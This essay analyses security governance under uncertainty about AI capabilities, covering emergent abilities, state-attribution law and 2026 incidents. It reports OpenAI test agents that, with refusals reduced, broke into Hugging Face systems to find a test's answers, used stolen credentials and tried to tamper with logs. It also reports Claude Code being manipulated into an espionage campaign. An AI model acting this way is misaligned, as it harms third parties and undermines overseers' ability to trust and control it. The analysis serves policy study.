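# Security Governance Under Deep Uncertainty About AI Capabilities

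## What deep uncertainty is, and why privately built AI produces it

Security governance consists of the rules, institutions and practices that states and others use to prevent, limit and respond to serious threats. It includes arms control treaties, sanctions, the law on the use of force and the policing of cyberattacks. Most of these arrangements developed in response to dangers that states owned or could at least count, such as warships, missiles and stocks of enriched uranium. Advanced AI differs on both points. Private companies, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable models, and before training a model, they often cannot predict what it will be able to do.

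This is a problem for the six ideas officials usually use to reason about security, because each works only if somebody already knows a certain kind of fact. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and whether it legally counts as the act of a state, so it requires an actor whom investigators can identify. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It also requires an actor, one whose choices contributed to the result. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, judge cases and enforce decisions, and it usually depends on where the act happened or where the person or company is. A state deters an act by making the actor's expected losses exceed its expected gains, through threatened punishment or denial of success, so it needs some estimate of both the losses and the gains. Proportionality requires that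 a measure or response not exceed what the threat, injury or aim justifies, so somebody must know the rough size of the harm. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement or a rule, and for this inspectors need an object to count or measure.

Officials have never had all of these facts. Detectives work from partial evidence, and generals guess at the enemy's strength. So ignorance alone proves little against the six ideas, and the kind of ignorance matters a good deal.

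### Risk, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Most later writers start from a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The measurable kind, he wrote, "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". A firm that knows the odds of every loss can spread its losses over many ventures and record them as a cost, like rent. A ship insurer is roughly in this position with storms.

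Ignorance about a known model lies between Knight's two cases. Someone drawing from an urn with an unknown proportion of red and black balls cannot state the chance of drawing red, but knows the possible results and knows that more draws will help estimate that chance. A navy looking for enemy submarines is in a similar position. It may not know how many are at sea, but it knows what a submarine is and how sonar finds one, and it can reduce its ignorance with more sonar.

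Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. The term comes from planning for long-lived problems such as climate and water supply. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, from that field, the parties may be unsure or divided about what belongs in the system they are dealing with, which results matter and how much each one counts, or what probabilities to give the uncertain inputs at the start. Disagreement alone is enough to meet this definition. If every expert is confident but the experts contradict one another, the minister who has to decide faces deep uncertainty even though no single expert does. More data may not help much, because people with different models interpret the same data differently.

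A single decision-maker can reasonably be expected to put a probability on anything, since refusing to do so leaves the guessing to people who know less. Climate scientists have argued about this for years. This argument is weaker in security governance, because a treaty, a court judgment or an alliance's threat has to rest on something that several parties accept, and one person's probabilities do not provide that, even if they are coherent. Some planning methods are designed for these conditions and do not need an agreed forecast.

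Forecasts of AI fit the definition rather well. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND; language models drafted most of the text and staff checked it. The review found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Surveys of AI researchers also vary. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. When the surveyors asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts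 put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

Governments have faced the same range of possible futures. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation held a workshop in Ottawa with Canada's Privy Council Office for about thirty officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five paths to 2030 that the workshop considered. On the lowest, "stall", AI in 2030 is barely more capable than at the start. "Plateau" and "fast" come next, then "accelerating", in which AI matches people at most or all cognitive work. On the highest, "exponential", AI may exceed all of humanity combined. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought a stall unlikely, and later events have made it less likely still, but they gave no probabilities for the other four. Nobody in this field can offer much more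 than a list of futures without agreed probabilities. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, also accept this uncertainty and conclude that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether or not they believe in rapid progress.

### Steady trends

Some trends in AI are predictable, and they are among the steadiest in technology. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, so that the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. As engineers add computation, data and parameters, the model's prediction error, called "loss", falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) noted that such curves had held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

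The inputs have also grown steadily. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. They also cite METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which measured how long a software task models can finish alone half the time, based on how long the task takes a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Extending these trends in 2022 would have given better forecasts than most pundits made.

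A security ministry needs to know whether the next model can find a way into a power company's control network, and rarely needs to know the model's loss or its average score over many tasks. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these measurable quantities and the abilities people care about is unclear, and that extending a trend cannot reveal a break in it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

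Wei and colleagues gave the best-known account of why particular abilities don't follow the trends. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³.

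In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that its design or training was at fault, and proposed a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, with roughly eight times the computation, and it passed. GPT-3's developers were therefore wrong about why their model failed, which is a more serious kind of ignorance than making a prediction that is off by a few percent.

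The reply came a year later. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly p^L. Take an answer of five tokens. At p = 0.5 the model scores 3 percent, at 0.7 it scores 17 percent and at 0.9 it scores 59 percent. Nothing sudden has happened inside the model, yet the plotted score lies flat and then shoots up. (The formula treats the tokens as independent, which they concede is false but close enough.)

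"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. Improvement became smooth when the scoring counted wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong. With many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

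Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved while the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict where the scores would rise sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two broad tests of knowledge, scores still rose sharply once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but that simpler proxy tasks give some warning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

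*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best new evidence on the mechanism. The researchers studied a public family of small models with ten training runs at each size, identical except for the random numbers used at the start. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to repeat a sequence. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to do so, but at different points in training. The probability that the model gave to the correct next token stayed near zero and then jumped. Because this measure is continuous, the scoring rule cannot have created the jump. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump,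 most of the ability appeared at once.

These results may not hold for larger models. The largest model tested has 410 million parameters, and GPT-3 was already about four hundred times bigger in 2020. The larger models in the experiment also learned each skill earlier and more reliably, so chance seems to matter less for any given skill as models grow. It may affect harder skills instead, but the experiment cannot show whether it does.

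The dispute matters less for security than one might expect, because many harmful acts are all-or-nothing. An intrusion that needs twenty steps in a row succeeds about 12 percent of the time if each step works 90 percent of the time, and about 82 percent of the time if each works 99 percent of the time. An official who sees only completed intrusions will see a sudden jump in success even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right. If they are, measuring the individual steps could give warning of the jump, but the people best placed to take those measurements work for the developer.

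### Evidence from 2026

Events in 2026 strengthened the case that AI capabilities can change unexpectedly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When it was released, people could solve all of it, and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). Scores may have climbed quite evenly between those dates. Still, most governments take longer than eight months to write a regulation, and a planner who treated the March result as a lasting limit of the technology would have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

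The second piece of evidence is in some ways more troubling, because it concerns the smooth decline in pretraining loss, which had been the strongest argument that AI progress was predictable. In November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This is one company's record on one kind of text, so it is too early to conclude that the scaling laws have failed. But loss had been falling faster than expected for most of a year before outsiders had the figures to notice.

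### Prompts, tools and time to reason

Prompting and further training can still change what a finished model can do. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Extra training on written instructions hurt models trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer but helped those trained with 10²³. Someone who tried either technique on a small model would have dismissed it.

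Since autumn 2024 developers have also let models reason for longer before they answer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that this makes it harder to understand what a model can do, because tasks that are impossible at low effort become achievable with enough computation. Further training after the main run also makes a model's abilities harder to judge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this training draws out latent abilities, so that models built with similar amounts of computation differ widely. A model's test score can also depend on the setup used. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 percent with the standard setup and at 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart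 But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, because it depends on the instructions, tools and budget the testers used. A user with a better method or more money, whether hostile or harmless, may get the model to do more months after the developer declared it safe.

### What private development adds

These problems would trouble even a government that built its own models. Most governments don't, and the scale of private spending is much of the reason. Pruet and colleagues estimate that American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest cloud companies spent several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The US Department of Defense planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing that year. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI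 now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

The developer of a model sees its abilities first, in internal tests, and decides when others will see them. The gap between the models that exist and those the public can use has become large. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A foreign ministry that bases its view of AI on the products it can buy is therefore studying older models.

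Disclosure is also largely the company's choice. For example, the acceleration began early in 2026, and outsiders could calculate it in November because OpenAI had decided to publish the loss record that METR used. Sarma and colleagues think the most important leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the companies are best placed to track it. They add that a company might keep these figures private because competitors would learn from them and regulators or the press might react badly. Outsiders would then have to rely on indirect signs, which are far less reliable.

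Governments do have some knowledge of their own, since Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do some testing. Intelligence agencies also have long experience of knowledge gaps, though often the state was the side that knew more. Pruet and colleagues note that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before academics described it openly.

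Before training, neither the developer nor the government knows what a model will do, and requiring disclosure cannot fix that. After training and testing, the developer knows a fair amount, while the government may know very little. This is an ordinary information gap that rules could narrow. Much of the public argument confuses these two situations, so companies seem to be hiding knowledge about future models that they do not have, and to know less about their existing models than they do.

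### What security leaders told OpenAI

OpenAI's paper is the fullest attempt so far by a frontier developer to describe the problem from the state's point of view. Pruet and colleagues tried to identify the technical uncertainties that, if resolved, would most help people reason about international security, and they avoided predicting dates. They interviewed senior figures in national security and experts on the economics of AI. The eighteen people they thank include former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, the directors of Los Alamos National Laboratory and RAND, and General Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre.

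None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict this future or knew the best course. Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. But not all the interviewees thought the problem was missing information. One expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap", and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the military's ability to absorb AI mattered more than the technology itself. If they are right, better data from the companies would change less than the paper suggests.

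From this material Pruet and colleagues drew up a list of a dozen or so open technical questions under three headings.

- **Force and deterrence.** When and how will AI speed up militarily significant science? How far will it lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks? What would let it surpass people at strategy and negotiation?
- **Resources for national power.** Will computing capacity become decisive? How much computing and research does each important threshold of capability require, and how fast will the cost fall?
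- **Understanding rivals.** Can AI work out protected secrets from unprotected information? Could a state make major discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside?

They also separate gradual from abrupt gains in capability, a difference that bears on deterrence.

Their main example is the United States' plan to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and deter attack because an enemy cannot find them. If AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The science would then be fifty years past the point expected at the end of the class's service life before the twelfth submarine had made its first deployment.

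The factor of ten is an assumption, and the paper gives no evidence that it is likely. It does draw on real research, in which people are using AI to detect a hull's faint magnetic trace against background noise and to look for superconductors that would make better sensors, though the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough in superconductors. The example is useful because experts disagree about the mechanism as well as the number. Pruet and colleagues cite both the aim of Microsoft's chief executive to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and a warning from the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down by producing good predictions from wrong theories. A naval planner cannot set a budget by averaging those two views. Pruet and colleagues concede that other technologies are uncertain too, but uncertainty about lasers or hypersonic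 missiles leaves little room to debate whether small groups could undermine states.

The evidence has limits. All eighteen interviewees are American or work at American institutions, one is OpenAI's own chief economist, and the paper does not explain how they were chosen. A company that concludes the world needs more information from AI companies also has an interest in providing it. None of this makes the conclusion wrong, and Sarma and colleagues reached a similar one from outside the industry. However, they would place capability testing outside the companies.

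### The contrast with early nuclear weapons

Pruet and colleagues think the nearest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War, when new weapons forced governments to fundamentally rethink security. They say that period also involved close calls and a great deal of luck. However, the parallel fails on who owns the technology and how much governments know about it in advance.

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Companies such as DuPont built plants for it, but under government contract and for a weapon the government had ordered. The physicists understood the chain reaction well enough to design for it, though before the first test in July 1945 they disagreed about how large the explosion would be. In 1954, the Castle Bravo test produced about two and a half times the expected yield because the designers had overlooked a reaction in the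 fuel. Even a well-understood weapon could surprise its makers and kill people as a result. But the surprise concerned the size of an effect they had set out to produce, and they didn't have to consider whether the bomb would also have an unrelated capability, such as breaking codes. The government also learned the yield as soon as the scientists did.

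## Attribution: establishing who is behind an AI-run attack

In the early 1950s, only three governments could build a nuclear weapon, so anyone who detected a nuclear explosion had few suspects. An intrusion by AI agents could have come from many more sources. These agents are models set up to pursue a goal through many actions without approval of each one, and an army, a criminal gang, a student or the model's own developer can all run them.

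Attributing an AI-run intrusion means establishing which system acted, who was running it, and whether a state is legally responsible. Each question needs its own evidence. Traces on the victim's machines may show that agents were at work, and sometimes which model they used. Knowing the model can help investigators, but it doesn't identify the operator. For that, they usually need account records, payment details or intelligence sources. Legal responsibility depends on the operator's dealings with a government, which may have left no trace on any computer in the case.

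### When an act counts as a state's

The main legal text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of the rules on attribution as binding custom. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, so attribution alone does not establish responsibility. The articles list every ground for attributing conduct to a state, and if none applies, the state is not responsible for the act.

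Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, such as an army, a ministry or an intelligence service. Article 5 adds people and bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners, as long as they are acting in that capacity. Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state takes on private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The usual example is Iran in 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The occupation became Iran's own act once the government endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages.

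Lawyers argue mostly about the word "control" in Article 8. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to decide whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that the United States would be responsible only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Financing, organising and equipping the rebels was not enough, nor was selecting their targets and planning their operation as a whole.

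The appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), asking whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army. A state has overall control if it equips or finances an armed group and also helps to coordinate or plan its military activity, even if it directs no particular operation. The ICJ did not adopt this test. Cassese (2007), who had been one of the *Tadić* judges, recounts how the Court applied effective control to the Srebrenica massacre and concluded that the killings were not attributable to Yugoslavia. One judge dissented from that judgment (ICJ, 2007), calling effective control unsuitable where the state and the group share a criminal purpose. Rowe (2025) argues that the Court should switch to overall control for states that support armed groups. It has not done so, and the International Law Commission's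 commentary also follows *Nicaragua*.

The choice of test matters more with AI agents because a sponsor can supply a model, computing power and money, and leave the agents to find their own targets. That sponsor would probably not be responsible for the attack under the effective control test. It might be under the overall control test, but the *Tadić* judges meant that test for groups organised like an army, and for private individuals they required specific instructions. Four people running ten thousand agents could do the work of an organised force without its structure.

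Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that a state's responsibility does not change when an AI agent strays from its orders, because neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. This is right for a state's own organs, because Article 7 keeps a state responsible for an organ that exceeds its authority. A state whose army loses control of its AI agents is therefore still responsible for what they do.

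The argument seems hasty when applied to contractors. Article 8 attributes a contractor's conduct to a state only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it. Suppose a ministry hires a firm to probe one foreign network, and the firm's AI agents stray into a hospital's network in another country. The ministry could argue that the hospital was never part of the operation. It could not argue this if a military unit had run the same agents. A government that wants deniability therefore has a reason to have a private firm run its agents.

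### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

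Hugging Face could describe the attack in some detail but did not name a culprit. Its AI tools analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and rebuilt the timeline in hours, which the company said would usually take days. The attacking software looked like a framework built for security research, but the company did not know which model had driven the agents. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safety rules the attacker had bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

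Both possibilities assumed that an attacker had chosen a tool. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and for the test had made both less likely to refuse such work. Nobody at OpenAI had intended an attack, but the models had gone into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

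OpenAI later published a technical report describing how the identification unfolded. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd behaviour in one of its tests, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

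For several days, the operator seems to have known no more than the victim did. When a state or a gang attacks, its own people usually know, and intelligence agencies make use of that by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders and waiting for someone to boast. In this case there was no human plan to discover by those methods.

The server name pointed to the right company, but it could not by itself have established who was behind the attack. Attackers often work through machines they have already broken into, so OpenAI could just as well have been another victim. The name became good evidence only when OpenAI's files matched Hugging Face's. Even then, the companies' first public accounts of how the agents had got in differed materially, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said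 he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

On these facts, the intrusion is not attributable to the United States under any article, though small changes to the facts would change that. OpenAI is not an organ of the state, and it was not exercising governmental authority when it tested its own product. No government is known to have instructed or directed the test, and none has adopted the attack as its own.

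| Who runs the agents | Article | Is the attack a state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| A military cyber unit | 4 | Yes, even if the agents exceed their orders |
| A firm that the law empowers to conduct cyber operations for the state | 5 | Yes, while it acts in that capacity |
| A firm attacking a target on a ministry's instructions | 8 | Yes, for that operation |
| A firm that a ministry funds and equips but does not direct | 8 | No under effective control; perhaps under overall control, if the firm resembles an organised armed group |
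| A company testing its own models | None | No |
| A company whose government later adopts the attack as its own | 11 | Yes |

The victim of an attack would see much the same thing on its servers in every row. A state that did not commit an attack may still have breached its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps against serious harm from its territory. In that case, the state is responsible only for its own failure, and the attack itself is still attributed to the company.

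### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

Some researchers have tried to adapt attribution to autonomous systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which has three levels. A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another.

- At the technical level, forensic evidence must establish that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. Several independent markers must point the same way, and none of them would be enough alone.
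- At the operational level, a record must identify the unit or commander who configured the system and switched it on.
- At the command level, evidence must show that the commander who authorised the operation knew or should have known what category of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against its unlawful use. This standard comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court.

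Malik and colleagues apply the levels to three operations. They rate the technical evidence as strong for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They treat Russia's part in NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, as settled at the technical level, because an American indictment of six Russian officers set out reused code and overlapping infrastructure. The technical evidence is weak for Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that US agencies attributed to China, because the intruders used tools already on the networks. The public record does not satisfy the operational or the command level in any of the three cases.

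Malik and colleagues are right that lawyers invoke Article 8 too often. If a military cyber command runs the agents, Article 4 is enough to attribute the attack to the state, and invoking *Nicaragua* only makes the claim harder to prove. They are also candid that the command level of their framework is weak. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in *Blaškić* that a commander must have had information that put him on notice of crimes, and that knowing of some risk was not enough. The Rome Statute is broader, since it also covers commanders who should have known. But an agent working at machine speed may do its damage before any warning reaches a commander, and it is hard to say what the commander should have known by then.

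The Hugging Face case exposes a bigger problem with all three levels, which is that they presuppose a state. The technical level is meant to establish which system acted, but its definition already requires that a state controlled the system. Hugging Face could not have used this level between 16 and 20 July, because it did not know whether a state was involved. After 21 July there was no state to assess. Investigators need a first stage that identifies the system and its operator without assuming what kind of operator it is, followed by a legal test. In their companion paper, Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they do not supply an attribution standard.

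The three cases are also a poor test of a framework for AI. Stuxnet and NotPetya were conventional programs that followed fixed code. Malik and colleagues call Volt Typhoon AI-driven, but the US government's advisory on the campaign describes people typing commands.

### Why the base rate decides the answer

Suppose an investigator in mid-July had wondered whether an AI company's agents had broken in by accident. Evidence such as machine-speed activity, no ransom demand and no stolen data for sale might favour that idea. To use invented numbers, suppose this evidence is 80 percent likely if a company's agents did it by accident and 5 percent likely if anyone else did it. The evidence would then be fairly strong, because it is sixteen times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second.

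Bayes' theorem combines the evidence with the prior probability p, which is the chance that company agents were responsible before anyone looked at the evidence:

posterior = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Prior probability of company agents | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 3% |
| 2% | about 25% |
| 10% | about 64% |

The same evidence supports "almost certainly not", "quite possibly" or "probably", depending on the prior. The accident becomes more likely than all other explanations combined only when its prior reaches about 6 percent. An investigator who never considers the accident in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

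The prior should come from a base rate, the share of similar intrusions that company agents have caused by accident. Nobody outside the companies knew that rate. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so a count of public cases before then would have been zero. That count is a poor estimate of the rate because the companies hold the records and may not have searched them. On 28 July, OpenAI said its review was finding a small number of other cases in which models had used exposed credentials on outside services. Four of the accounts accessed were part of the Hugging Face incident, and models had accessed a few more during other tests. The review had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

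This is deep uncertainty as defined earlier, because the parties have no agreed prior. Two allied governments could read the same forensic report, reason correctly, and end up at 3 percent and 64 percent. Specific evidence would narrow that gap much faster than more evidence of the same general kind. Suppose the victim's stolen credentials turn up in a company's own files, and that such a match is a thousand times as likely if the company's agents were responsible. If the match is independent of the earlier evidence, the two together raise the probability to about 97 percent even from the 0.2 percent prior. From the other two priors it rises above 99 percent, and the disagreement no longer matters. Only OpenAI could supply that match.

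### What providers can see

A fairly optimistic reply to everything above is that AI will make attribution easier, because the companies that run models on their own servers for customers, called providers, have records of accounts, requests and times. No third party keeps comparable records on a human hacker working by hand.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best example, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Someone had manipulated its Claude Code tool into trying to infiltrate about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned the accounts as it found them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical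 decision points per campaign.

Anthropic could also see what the people behind the attack did. They chose the targets, and Anthropic's full report describes them approving the move from reconnaissance to active intrusion and deciding what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes on review. A victim would have seen only what Claude did. Anthropic could tell that people had intended the attack, whereas nobody intended the July 2026 intrusion, which looked fairly similar from outside.

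Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish the evidence for the link to China. Security practitioners complained, and The Stack quoted a consultant who objected that defenders had not received a single indicator of compromise (a technical trace that other victims can look for) or "attribution hint". In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, critics contrasted this lack of detail with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, since publishing it can teach attackers how the company caught them, but outsiders had to judge the claim mainly by Anthropic's reputation.

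Even if the claim is true, it does not establish that China is legally responsible, because "state-sponsored" is not a legal category. The group could be a unit of an intelligence service, which falls under Article 4, or a contractor acting on instructions, which falls under Article 8. It could also be a gang that a ministry pays but does not direct, and under *Nicaragua* payment alone is not enough to attribute the gang's acts to the state. Even if the acts are attributable to China, it might not have breached any obligation, because international law has no general ban on espionage.

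According to Anthropic, the attackers in this campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and wrote little malware of their own. Attackers who use the same free tools as everyone else leave fewer clues like the reused code that helped tie NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. As a result, AI providers may now hold more of the useful evidence relative to victims than they used to.

This helps only if the provider looks for the evidence. OpenAI's systems held evidence of the intrusion from the start, but the connection was not discovered until a week after the attack ended. The victim also has to know which provider to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so an attacker who divides the work among several companies' models leaves each company with evidence of only part of the attack.

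A provider may also be a suspect, as OpenAI was, or have a commercial interest in how the incident is described. Outsiders can check the provider's account, but so far they have done so on the provider's terms. For the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in all. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for much wider access in future cases, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. The logs also need checking, because agents in the July incident tried to tamper with some of them, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

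Open-weight models are the largest gap, because a user who runs one on private machines leaves no log with a provider. Hugging Face did its forensic work with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after commercial models refused to process the attack data, and it noted as an advantage that none of the data left its own systems. An attacker who runs an open-weight model gets the same privacy. Providers' logs should therefore make it easier to identify careless attackers, and accidents at companies that choose to cooperate. The logs offer very little help with the attacks that worry governments most, those by capable state services that want to stay hidden, because such a service can download a model.

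### What officials do without an answer

Exercises at RAND give some idea of how much depends on knowing who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour session was designed for 10 to 16 players, who took the roles of senior American officials advising the president.

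The scenario had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. The players did not learn who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide, with no known motive.

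In every run the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, and the responses they preferred for each culprit were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks before the agents spread further. Mistaking a rogue AI for a Chinese attack would therefore waste effort and alienate the country whose help mattered most.

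The exercises are modest evidence. They involved fifty people, seventeen of them current or former government officials and most of the rest analysts. The organisers built uncertainty about the culprit into the first turn and invited the players to discuss it, so it is not very surprising that attribution emerged as a key issue. The finding that the responses ruled one another out is stronger, because it follows from what each response requires.

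The players also asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. A year later, the Hugging Face case showed why they might need one. The right response to an accident at an American company is to call the company and have it switch the agents off, which none of the three suspects in the exercise would bring to mind.

The players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can do most of this at home on the first day without accusing anyone. Isolating a data centre in another country is harder, because the host government will want to know whose agents are thought to be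 in it and what the evidence is.

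## Accountability: who answers for what a private AI system does

By 21 July 2026 the public knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Knowing this did not settle who had to explain the attack, who could question the explanation, or what would happen if it was poor.

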